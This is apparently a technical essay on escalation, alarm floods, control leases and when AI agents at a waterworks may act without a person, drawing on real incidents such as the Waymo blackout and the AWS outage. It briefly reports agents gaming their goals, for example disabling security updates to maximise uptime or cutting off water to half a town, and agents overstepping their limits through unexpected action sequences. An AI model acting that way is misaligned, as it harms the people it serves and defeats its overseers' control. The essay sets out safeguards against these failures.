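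Suppose each of the three people independently answers within ten minutes on 80% of nights. All three then fail to answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of nights, whether the agent calls them together or in turn. Calling them together gets an answer up to 20 minutes sooner, but it wakes all three for every false alarm, and each may assume that another has taken charge. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists that assumption among the weaknesses of systems that spread approvals over several reviewers. The tank has 39 minutes to spare, so the agent can call people in turn, but that would take too long for a process with a time limit of 40 minutes.

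The 0.8% figure also holds only if the three people fail to answer for separate reasons. A storm that cuts power to the pumps may also take down the mobile network, leaving all three unreachable. One call on the list should go by another route, such as a landline or radio, to a place where someone is awake. The neighbouring utility's control room would work if it has staff at night. The people on the list also need to know what to do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that listing someone in an escalation table doesn't preserve their skill. A duty manager who last started a pump five years ago may only be able to approve the link.

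Some evidence from customer service suggests that late escalation works less well. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which an AI agent handled customer chats and passed some on to people. When the agent had reached the limits of its technical ability, the workers could on average make up for it, although the chats lasted 19.1% longer than comparable ones that people handled from the start. When customers had already become upset, the chats lasted 40.8% longer and the workers were much less able to restore the quality of service. Customers' ratings fell less when workers stepped in early on their own initiative. The upset customers may have had harder problems to begin with, and customer chats differ from infrastructure failures, but an operator who is called late to a tank losing 5 m³ a minute also has fewer options.

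If nobody answers a request for approval before it times out, Nguyen and colleagues advise treating it as rejected, because an attacker could otherwise submit a dangerous request on a Friday evening and wait for it to be approved automatically. This is good advice for a payment or a database change, where a rejection leaves things as they were, but at the tank the water keeps falling after a rejection. The town can address both concerns by allowing the agent, when nobody answers, to take only actions that the town approved in advance, such as opening the link at 03:30, and not ones that the agent proposes that night.

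### What the message has to contain

At 02:21, the operator's phone could show this text while the agent reads it aloud:

> The pumps have been off since 02:00. Their motor current is zero and the cause is unknown. The tank holds 1,095 m³, is losing 300 m³ an hour, and will reach the fire reserve at 04:00. We need you to restart the pumps or approve the link to the neighbouring utility. Without a decision, the link will start opening at 03:30. You are the first of three people on the call list, and the deputy will be called at 02:31. You can accept by pressing 1 and saying when the tank will reach the fire reserve. This is problem 17.

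The message starts with the fault, the evidence for it and what the agents don't know. It gives the time at which harm begins as a clock time, because "in 99 minutes" is wrong if the recipient reads it late. It then states what the agents want from her and what will happen if she does nothing. Without that last part, she might assume that everything waits for her, or that the system is handling the problem. The message also lists who else was called and when, so she can tell whether anyone else is dealing with the fault, and includes a problem number so that the deputy and the neighbouring utility can refer to the same event.

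The agent needs to update its message for each later call. At 02:41 it has to tell the duty manager that the tank holds 995 m³ and that neither the operator nor the deputy has answered. If it only repeated the first message, the duty manager would think there were 20 more minutes left than there are.

### The Waymo blackout of 20 December 2025

In the tank case, one problem goes to three people, whereas Waymo's remote staff had hundreds of cars that needed an answer at about the same time.

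On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first asked a human remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the day, that it had introduced these checks out of caution in the early days of the service. The checks had worked during smaller outages. That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

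Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 PM, the company began to recall some cars because its own facilities had also lost power. At around 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume and the answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which made the traffic jams worse. At about 5:55 PM, the company suspended rides and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

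City officials described the effects at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The supervisor who led the hearing noted that the law allows 30 seconds. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline.

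SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppages, which are stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. A car that got stuck at three intersections counts three times. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 PM, an average of just under two stoppages each. More than 96% of stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest, fewer than 64, match the 63 manual retrievals that SFCTA lists.

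Waymo notes that the 1,593 stoppages include stops for ordinary traffic, erratic drivers and general congestion, so they aren't a count of unanswered requests either. The company first refused to give regulators any numbers, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. At the hearing it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had per remote operator, but it did say it had about 70 remote assistants. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet across several cities at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per assistant if all 70 were on duty.

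The evidence for the backlog comes from Waymo itself, and outsiders first considered other causes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the outage might have cut the cars' wireless links, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also suspected that the requests were handled poorly, a problem he had seen elsewhere in the industry. He argued that if a company sorts, queues and reassigns requests badly, delays can grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo's later account supports the overload explanation but doesn't show how well the company managed its queue.

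### How a queue grows

Waymo hasn't published its request rates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the remote staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour and normally receive 300, a quarter of their capacity. A blackout then raises the load to 1,800 an hour.

| Time since the blackout began | Received | Answered | Waiting | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 300 | 200 | 100 | 5 minutes |
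| 30 minutes | 900 | 600 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 1,200 | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 2 hours | 3,600 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1 hour |

The delay is the number waiting divided by the capacity:

*delay = (arrival rate − capacity) × time ÷ capacity*

Each hour of the blackout adds half an hour to the wait for a new request, although each assistant works as fast as ever. If the load returned to normal after one hour, the staff would clear the queue in 40 minutes, at 900 requests an hour.

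The real situation is probably worse, because unanswered requests can lead to more requests. A car stopped at an intersection blocks the cars behind it, which may then ask for help too. Smith noticed in images from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. Automatic repeats can also add to the load. If each of the 600 waiting cars repeated its request every half hour, and the staff couldn't recognise the repeats, they would receive 1,200 extra requests an hour, which is as many as they can answer.

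*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a percentage doesn't define a policy unless it comes with the expected number of cases. A rule that sends 5% of decisions to a person creates 300 requests an hour when the cars make 6,000 decisions an hour, and 1,800 when they make 36,000. In a blackout the percentage also rises, because the cars all have trouble with the same situations.

### Grouping, ranking and expiry

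Adding staff helps up to a point. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters (in a report carried by Cyprus Mail) that the federal government should make sure backup remote operations exist for catastrophic failures. In the invented example, 50% more remote assistants would let the company keep up with the blackout, but a bigger event would still overwhelm them. Three rules for the requests themselves help more.

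**Requests that share a cause should be grouped.** If 1,500 of the 1,800 requests contain the same question about dark signals, one person can answer it once for the whole blacked-out area. The other 300 are the normal load. Waymo has since moved in this direction. According to its filing, a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there send fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals in a regionwide outage.

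An alert based on the request rate can come early. In the invented example, a program that expects 25 requests every five minutes would count 150 in the first five minutes of the blackout, when only 50 would be waiting and the delay would be two and a half minutes. In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of service. Part of that time passed because the company wanted to get riders to their destinations first, and because PG&E's estimates for restoring the power had proved too optimistic.

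Grouping requests also means that one wrong answer affects 1,500 cars instead of one. The person answering should see a few of the individual cases, and any request that contains something unusual, such as a police officer directing traffic, should stay outside the group.

**Staff should rank requests by the harm a delay would cause and the time left to prevent it.** If they answer requests in order of arrival, a car that starts blocking an ambulance an hour in waits 30 minutes like all the others. If 5% of requests are urgent, or 90 an hour, the staff can answer those almost at once by letting the others wait slightly longer. Smith adds that a company has to rank the cars as one system, because freeing one particular car may release several behind it. Waymo told the hearing that it was creating a triage system. On the night itself, the way to get priority was through the mayor, who reached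 the company's executives quickly while the emergency department's calls sat on hold.

**Each request should have an expiry time and a fallback.** A car that asked for help half an hour ago may face a different scene by now, and an assistant who answers the old question wastes capacity. If requests expire after ten minutes and assistants answer 1,200 an hour, the queue can't grow beyond 200. The other 600 requests an hour expire, and their cars take the action that the designers chose for this case. The rule works only if that action isn't more waiting, and whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is. The tank's timetable follows the same rule, with 03:30 as the expiry time and the link as the fallback.

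A fix for dark traffic signals doesn't cover other events that can affect many cars at once. After traffic gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor called for statewide standards for driverless vehicles in major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November the company paused its service in the city again, this time because several cars had caused jams when they couldn't get through flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Neither event necessarily involved a backlog of requests, but both show how one cause can stop many cars. After the blackout, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should require proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

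### Alarm floods in control rooms

Operators at process plants faced the same overload decades earlier. An *alarm flood* is a period in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can deal with them. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published a guide with numerical limits in 1999, now in its fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). Standards bodies and companies use similar numbers. The limits below are for one operator and come from summaries by Control Global (*ASM Alarm Management Guidelines and ISA-18.2*), the equipment maker Emerson and the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

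| Alarms in 10 minutes | What the guidance makes of them |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | Very likely acceptable as an average |
| 1 to 2 | Still within the target for the average |
| Fewer than 10, after an upset | Should be manageable, but may be difficult |
| More than 10 | Alarm flood |
| 20 to 100, after an upset | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100, after an upset | Excessive; the operator will probably stop using the alarm system |

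An alarm flood ends only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes, according to definitions published by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body. Only about 5% of alarms should have high priority, because the ranking stops being useful if too many alarms are marked urgent.

On 20 September 2022, a fatal fire broke out at BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, after the operators at one console had received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours. Liquid naphtha, a flammable oil product, was overflowing into a drum meant for fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 PM. It had high priority and its own colour, but 55 alarms came in during the next few minutes, about one every nine seconds, and the operator took seven minutes to radio the staff outside. They drained the drum, some of the naphtha reached the ground, and its vapour caught fire at 6:46 PM. The U.S. Chemical Safety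 Board (CSB) concluded that the alarm flood had contributed to the accident by overwhelming and distracting the operators.

Most of the alarms carried little new information. There were 765 in the last hour and a quarter before the fire, and six sources produced nearly half of them. The most frequent, which went off 22 times in a single minute, reported a high flow into the drum from another part of the plant, a clue to where the liquid came from. If the system had shown it once, with a count of repeats, the operators might have had a better chance of using it. They had also *shelved*, or temporarily hidden, two high-level alarms on the tower that was overflowing with naphtha. Shelving is a normal way to reduce distracting alarms, and a plant can set it to end automatically, but the cause of the alarm remains.

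The usual measure of alarm floods wouldn't have caught a day like this. ISA-18.2, the main American standard, recommends that a system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. That allows about 7.2 hours a month, so an operator could spend a whole seven-hour shift in a flood and the plant would still meet the target. CSB recommended adding targets for each single flood, such as its peak rate and length. According to CSB, the refinery's new owner now analyses floods daily as well as monthly and follows up each console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

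A town's AI agents can easily flood its operator with messages. Suppose a power cut stops the pumps at six stations, and three agents at each report the problem every minute. The operator gets 180 messages in ten minutes, 18 times the flood limit, all from one cause. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar problem with approvals, where a single operation that passes through five agents can send a person five requests, who then approves them all without looking.

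ISA-18.2 lists several techniques an agent could apply before it calls anyone. It can wait briefly to see whether a reading settles, suppress alarms that follow from one it has already raised, and ignore those that are normal when a machine is off. An alarm that only requires the operator to pass information to somebody else could go directly to that person. For the six stations, one message would be enough. It would report that the power is off at all six, that the tank at the fourth will reach its fire reserve first, at 03:10, and what has to be done about that tank.

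### When a problem goes round in circles

Agents can also keep passing a problem to one another so that it never reaches anyone who can solve it, which is called *circular escalation*. Suppose the pump agent can't restart the pumps and reports an electrical fault to the supervising agent. The supervising agent asks the tank agent to confirm that the level is falling. The tank agent does so and refers the problem back to the pump agent, which is responsible for pumps. Each agent has completed its own task correctly, but none of them has phoned the operator.

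Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical customer service system with 45 agents, in which a case goes in a circle through five handovers and takes 23 minutes instead of 7. Each agent's monitoring looks normal, and the circle becomes visible only when someone combines the agents' records. The example comes from a list of threats that the team produced with the help of generative AI and had a certified specialist check, so it shows how the failure could work but not how often it happens.

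Related failures occur in practice. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents with real access to email, a chat service and files fell into conversational loops that used up resources. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examined endless loops in agents' code, including a program that called a language model again whenever the model's output included a request for another web search. The program had no limit on the number of calls or the time, so only the model's output could end the loop. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), on the software companies use to track tasks, describes a similar loop among people, "assignee ping pong", in which tickets bounce between the same employees. It recommends that the software detect such cycles and notify those involved.

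Some designs deliberately let the recipient send an escalated case back. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), a system for checking medical safety, AI agents work in tiers and pass difficult cases upwards. Agents at the next tier can reject a case and send it back with comments. This keeps trivial cases away from the top, but without a limit on returns, a case that the lower tier couldn't solve and the upper tier wouldn't take could keep going back and forth.

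The time limits make it worse if each handover starts a new limit. Suppose every agent gets ten minutes. Two full circles starting at 02:21 take six handovers and end at 03:21. The link has to start opening at 03:30, and no agent has called anyone on the list.

A few lines of ordinary code can prevent this. The problem keeps its number, its original deadline and a list of the agents that have already had it. No agent may pass it to another on the list, and after two handovers it goes to a person. If nobody answers, the controller still opens the link itself at 03:30, when the timetable ends.

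## Who may act while the operator is away, and how control returns

If nobody answers the calls, a controller opens the link at 03:30 under an approval the town gave months earlier. *Machine authority* is permission to change equipment without first asking a person. Whether controllers need it is a separate question from whether an AI agent should have it, but people often use arguments that controllers need it to justify giving it to an AI agent.

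### The argument for letting an agent act

The full argument has four steps:

1. Some time budgets are shorter than any human response.
2. Doing nothing is also a choice.
3. People therefore have to authorise some actions beforehand.
4. An AI agent should choose among these actions.

Some processes, such as a short circuit, move too fast for people to respond. At the tank, whether a person can respond in time depends on the water level. If the alarm comes 20 minutes after the pumps stop and the operator needs an hour to wake up and drive there, she arrives 80 minutes after the stop, when the town has used 400 m³. She can protect the 600 m³ fire reserve only if the tank held at least 1,000 m³ when the pumps stopped. Someone on night duty at the pumping station might respond within five minutes of the alarm, which would lower the required level to 725 m³. The town can therefore reduce how often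 it needs a machine to act by paying for staff or a larger tank.

Doing nothing has consequences too, because the tank loses 5 m³ a minute while everyone waits. But waiting also brings new information, and an unnecessary action can add a second fault to the first. Suppose that acting without need costs *C*, that failing to act on a real fault costs *L*, and that acting in time prevents the whole loss. If the probability of a fault is *p*, acting is cheaper on average when

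*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If opening the link unnecessarily costs $1,000 in bought water, and a tank below its fire reserve costs $49,000 on average, the controller should open the link once the chance of a fault exceeds 2%. If cutting off a district costs $25,000 when unnecessary and saves $50,000 when needed, the controller should leave the district connected unless the chance of a fault exceeds one third.

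Someone always decides in advance what a controller does when no operator answers, even if only by leaving the case out of its program. It's better to decide this deliberately, but an approval can go out of date, for example when the town fits smaller pumps. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies warn that an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only when it starts up. The controller should therefore recheck the conditions for an approved action just before it acts. An attacker can also create or fake those conditions, for instance by jamming the operator's phone and faking a motor current of zero, so the town should approve only actions whose harm it could accept if someone triggered them on purpose.

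The last step doesn't follow, because the others only justify acting without a person, and a few lines of ordinary code can do that. The code can open the link when the volume falls to 750 m³, the motor current is zero and no authorised person has cancelled the action. It always does the same thing given the same inputs, whereas the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an agent may act differently on identical prompts. An engineer can also test every case, since three devices with two positions each and four bands of water level give only 32 combinations.

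The case for agents is stronger in larger systems. Twenty such devices have more than a million combinations, and no engineer will write a rule for each. An agent might recognise a mixture of faults that nobody listed. But nobody can check its behaviour in a million cases either, and conventional optimisation programs can search the same combinations within explicit limits. Agents also find unintended ways to meet a goal. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's running time that disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to keep the tank above 600 m³ could similarly cut off water to half the town.

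The agent and the fixed program can share the work. The agent diagnoses the fault and proposes an action, and the program carries it out only if the action is on the approved list and the program's own checks pass. If the agent chooses badly, the town still gets an acceptable action, though not the best one. With only one tank and one link, however, there are few actions to choose from, and the fixed program could do the whole job.

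### What official guidance allows

CISA and its partners advise against much active AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, and they want operators and engineers involved in critical decisions. They advise companies to set thresholds for poor AI performance at which a process returns to non-AI control, and to make sure that every process with AI in it can revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They hold people responsible for functional safety and write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

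The May 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners focuses on IT environments and refers readers to CISA's document for governance in OT. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person approve any high-impact action in advance. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval, and they should sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when they are high. The agents should at least use different models, because copies of one model may all approve the same mistake. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations should begin with lower-risk uses before they expand an agent's autonomy.

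The agencies also recommend that an agent stop when it is uncertain and escalate to a human reviewer. Like treating an unanswered request as rejected, this works for office software, but here the tank keeps emptying while the agent waits. CISA's advice to revert to conventional automation works better here, because the agent can stop and the fixed program can still open the link at 03:30.

Both documents are advice. CISA's states that it imposes no requirements and notes that current AI standards mostly address IT. The EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so people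 could disagree about what the Act requires when a plant's only operator is asleep.

### Sorting actions by whether someone can undo them

The advice to sort actions by reversibility leads to a simple scheme for the tank:

| Class | Examples | What the controllers may do if no operator answers |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Read gauges, compare reports, call people | Always allowed, with a limit on the number of messages |
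| Reversible action within limits | Restart the pumps, switch them off for a short test, open the link | Allowed if the town approved the action beforehand and a fixed program confirms the limits |
| Irreversible action | Drain the tank, delete records, run a pump with its protection disabled | Not allowed for any AI agent; only a person, or a fixed protection device built for the purpose, may do it |

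The class of an action can change with the state of the equipment. Switching the pumps off is reversible for two hours if the tank holds 1,200 m³, but for only ten minutes if it holds 650 m³. The limits must therefore specify both water level and duration. For example, the pump agent might be allowed to switch the pumps off for at most 15 minutes, and only when the tank holds more than 900 m³. At average demand, that would use 75 m³ and leave at least 825 m³.

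It also matters whether the effects of an action can be undone, not just the action itself. A controller can close the link again within half an hour, but if the neighbouring utility's water is contaminated, closing the link won't undo the harm to people who have already drunk it. The controllers should therefore check the water quality before they open the link.

Two actions that are each reversible can also do permanent damage together, as closing the inlet valve and starting the pumps would. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may combine actions in sequences that nobody expected. The program that checks the limits should therefore work out what state each action would leave the equipment in, and the agent should have no way to change that program.

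### Permissions that expire and numbers that only rise

Two controllers can work against each other even when both are acting within their limits. A *lease* is permission to control something, and it expires unless its holder renews it. If the holder crashes, its lease runs out and another controller can take over without waiting for a reply.

An expiry time alone isn't enough, because a program that freezes doesn't notice that time has passed. Suppose the supervising agent has a lease on the link valve that lasts five minutes. A small program without AI issues the leases and gives each new holder a higher number. (If several controllers issue leases together, they need a quorum, so that two halves of a split group can't appoint different holders.)

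| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 03:20 | The supervising agent renews its lease, number 7. A brief spike in the motor current looks like a restart, so the agent decides to keep the link closed. It checks that its lease is valid and then freezes before it sends the command. |
| 03:25 | Lease 7 expires. |
| 03:26 | After a margin for differences between clocks, the backup gets lease 8 and sends that number to the valve. |
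| 03:30 | The motor current is zero, so the backup starts opening the link. |
| 03:36 | The supervising agent resumes where it stopped and sends "close the link" with number 7. |
| 03:36 | The valve has already recorded number 8, so it refuses the command and reports the attempt. |

Without the numbers, the valve would have closed, and the tank would have reached its fire reserve at 04:00 with no water coming in. The supervising agent followed its instructions and checked its permission, but the check was 16 minutes old. The valve has to do the checking because it is the last point before the equipment moves.

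The backup must also send its number to the valve before it does anything else, because the valve will accept commands with number 7 until it has recorded number 8. The valve must keep the number through a power cut, or it might accept an old command after restarting. The numbers give the order of the holders but not the order of each holder's commands, so each command also needs its own number and time.

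Lease length involves a tradeoff like that of a heartbeat timeout. A five-minute lease can leave the valve without a working controller for up to about six minutes, during which the tank loses 30 m³. A shorter lease would reduce this gap, but a healthy agent could then lose control more often when the radio link is congested.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, an automated program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, acted on an out-of-date check much like the supervising agent's. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began with the record that other computers use to find the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in Northern Virginia. A program called the Planner regularly writes new plans for such records, and three independent copies of another program, the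 Enactor, apply them, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

That night, unusual delays slowed one Enactor as it worked through its list. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up that deletes plans many generations old. At the same time, the slow Enactor wrote its old plan over the newer one for DynamoDB's main address in the region. The clean-up deleted this old plan although it was now in use, which left the record empty. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

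New connections to the database failed from 11:48 PM. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later and restored the record at 2:25 AM. If the record itself had rejected any plan older than the last one it accepted, as the valve does with lease numbers, the slow Enactor could not have replaced the new plan. Deleting a plan is also irreversible, and the clean-up program did so based on the plan's age, without checking whether anything still depended on it.

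The outage also affected another AWS program, which holds a lease on each physical server that runs customers' virtual machines and checks in with every server every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running carried on, but AWS couldn't start new ones on servers without a lease. When the database came back, the program tried to re-establish so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers slowed the incoming work, restarted some of the machines, and had all the leases back by 5:28 AM, three hours after the database recovered.

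At a waterworks, an expired lease should prevent new commands but leave a running pump running, as it did with the virtual machines. Controllers that lose their leases together should renew them at staggered times. The approved actions also need a combined limit across controllers. Later that morning, faulty health checks caused AWS's automation to take working equipment out of service, and the company is now limiting how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic over many servers, can remove. If the controllers at six pumping stations all opened links to the same neighbouring utility, each might stay within its own limit while the neighbour ran short of water.

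### Aircraft that choose opposite manoeuvres

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners has a narrow kind of authority, although the pilots still move the controls. The unit on each aircraft tracks others nearby by radio. It first alerts the pilots to traffic and then, if a collision threatens, tells them to climb or descend. When one unit chooses a direction, it sends its choice by radio to the unit on the other aircraft, which then chooses the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit with the higher identification number reverses its choice. The units can settle this without a vote or help from the ground because both follow the same fixed rule.

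On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger plane approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. This account comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both units announce traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
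| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's unit announces "climb" and the Boeing's "descend". The Tupolev's pilot is already starting to descend. |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's crew begins to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that the unit says to climb. The pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew tells Zurich that it is descending on the unit's instruction. |
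| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's unit announces "increase climb". |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board, because one crew followed its unit and the other followed the controller. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source. If both had obeyed their units, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below it.

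The BFU found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had flown against the advice of its collision-avoidance unit. It also found organisational causes. The rules for the collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory, which left unclear whether its advice or the controller's instructions came first. The Zurich air traffic control company had also for years let one controller work while the other rested at quiet times of night. International rules now require pilots to follow the unit even if a controller tells them otherwise.

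That rule makes sense in the air because the units measure both aircraft's positions directly, the pilots have less than a minute, and the only choice is up or down. The Zurich controller also did not know what the units had announced. At the tank, the operator usually has an hour or more and can find out things the gauges don't measure, so her instructions should normally come first. The town has to decide whose instructions come first for each device and each kind of fault. It also has to tell everyone involved at once when a machine acts. Otherwise the operator might tell the tank agent to close the inlet valve while a fixed program is starting the pumps, with both machines following valid instructions.

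### The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland lands a small aircraft when the pilot can't. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it also starts itself if the pilot stops using the controls for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport that meets Garmin's criteria, sends radio messages, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It makes only a few choices, using rules Garmin set in advance, so it is evidence about conventional automation, not AI agents.

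On 20 December 2025, a King Air turboprop with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet on a flight from Aspen, Colorado. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland took over and landed the plane safely near Denver. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that Garmin confirmed this was Autoland's first use outside tests and demonstrations.

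Both pilots were conscious and could have taken back control. The company that operated the plane said the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud above mountains, with ice forming and no explanation for the pressure loss. It also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", which meant that taking back control would have required the pilots to take over every task at once in the middle of an emergency. They monitored the system and were ready to fly the plane themselves if it malfunctioned.

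The system wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation" by radio. Autoland had detected a loss of pressure and had no direct evidence about the pilots. One pilot made a few calls on the emergency frequency, but the tower controller treated the plane as if it had no working radio and closed the airport to other traffic. A message that gave the pressure loss as the reason and the pilots' condition as unknown would have been accurate and taken no longer to transmit.

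This account comes mostly from the plane's operator, and AvBrief reported shortly after the landing that US accident investigators were still deciding whether to open an investigation. One landing with two alert pilots on board is weak evidence of how often the system would fail without them. But it does show how a system that can only be fully on or off makes people reluctant to intervene. At the waterworks, the operator should be able to take over the pumps while the controllers keep the link open.

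### Giving the operator control again

Suppose nobody answered the calls that night, the backup opened the link, and the operator responds at 04:20. She needs a summary to act quickly and raw data to check the summary.

| Subject | The agents' summary | Raw data beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 600 m³, steady since 04:00 | Gauge readings since 02:00 and a separate pressure reading |
| Pumps | Stopped since 02:00, cause unknown; two restarts failed | Motor current, and the time of each start command |
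| Link | Open since 04:00 under the town's advance approval | Valve position and a metered inflow of 300 m³ an hour |
| Control | The backup holds lease 8 for the pumps and the link valve | List of leases, and the command the valve refused at 03:36 |
| Next steps | Nothing scheduled | List of pending commands and their deadlines |

The raw data matter because one wrong statement can mislead the next person, as the MISO operator's did in August 2003. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. At the pumping station, the operator can listen for the motor. The agencies also want logs to distinguish AI systems from people and other machines, so that the operator can see which of them sent each start command.

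To take over, the operator gets lease number 9 for the devices she wants to control. Each device confirms that it has recorded the new number and then refuses the backup's commands. A device that hasn't confirmed still obeys the backup, so her screen should show the state of each device separately. Nothing should move during the handover. The pumps stay off and the link stays open until she changes them, because a sudden change would leave her unsure whether she or the controllers had caused it.

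Handing control back to the agents needs the same care. If the operator drives home at 06:00 without handing it back, her lease on the pumps will run out. The lease would also run out if she lost her connection while working on one of them, so the controllers should call her before anyone else gets a lease.

Some equipment also goes into *lockout*, for example after a pump motor has failed to start several times, and won't run until someone resets it. A lockout means there is a problem the automatic logic couldn't fix, so the agent whose attempts led to it shouldn't be able to reset the equipment. The person who does should know the cause or have inspected the equipment, and should log the reason. If the system also counts software acting on someone's behalf as an operator, as the draft Agent Status Protocol does, the reset should require proof that a person was involved.

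AWS effectively locked out its own automation by disabling the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the fault and add protections before turning them on again. At the waterworks, an agent that has caused a lockout could return in stages, first allowed only to report and later to take reversible actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding an agent's permissions gradually in this way and reducing them after failures.

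The operator must be able to clear a lockout without relying on whatever failed. During the AWS outage, many customers couldn't sign in to the company's control website for about an hour and a half, and AWS had to repair some of its own internal tools before it could continue the recovery. The operator can't clear the pump's lockout through a website that needs the failed radio link, so the pumping station also needs a key or a switch on the wall.

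### A "stop pumps" message that arrives 50 minutes late

On another night, the operator reaches the station and restarts the pumps at 04:00, when the tank is down to its fire reserve. At 04:10 she sends "stop pumps" from her phone. The network delivers the message at 05:00. By then the tank holds 700 m³, and she doesn't answer when the controllers call.

| Why she may have sent it | If the pumps stop at 05:00 | If they keep running |
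|---|---|---|
| A mechanic was about to reach into a pump and is still there | The mechanic is safe | The mechanic may die |
| A motor was overheating | The motor may survive | The motor may burn out |
| She misread the gauge and feared an overflow | The town loses water for nothing | No harm |

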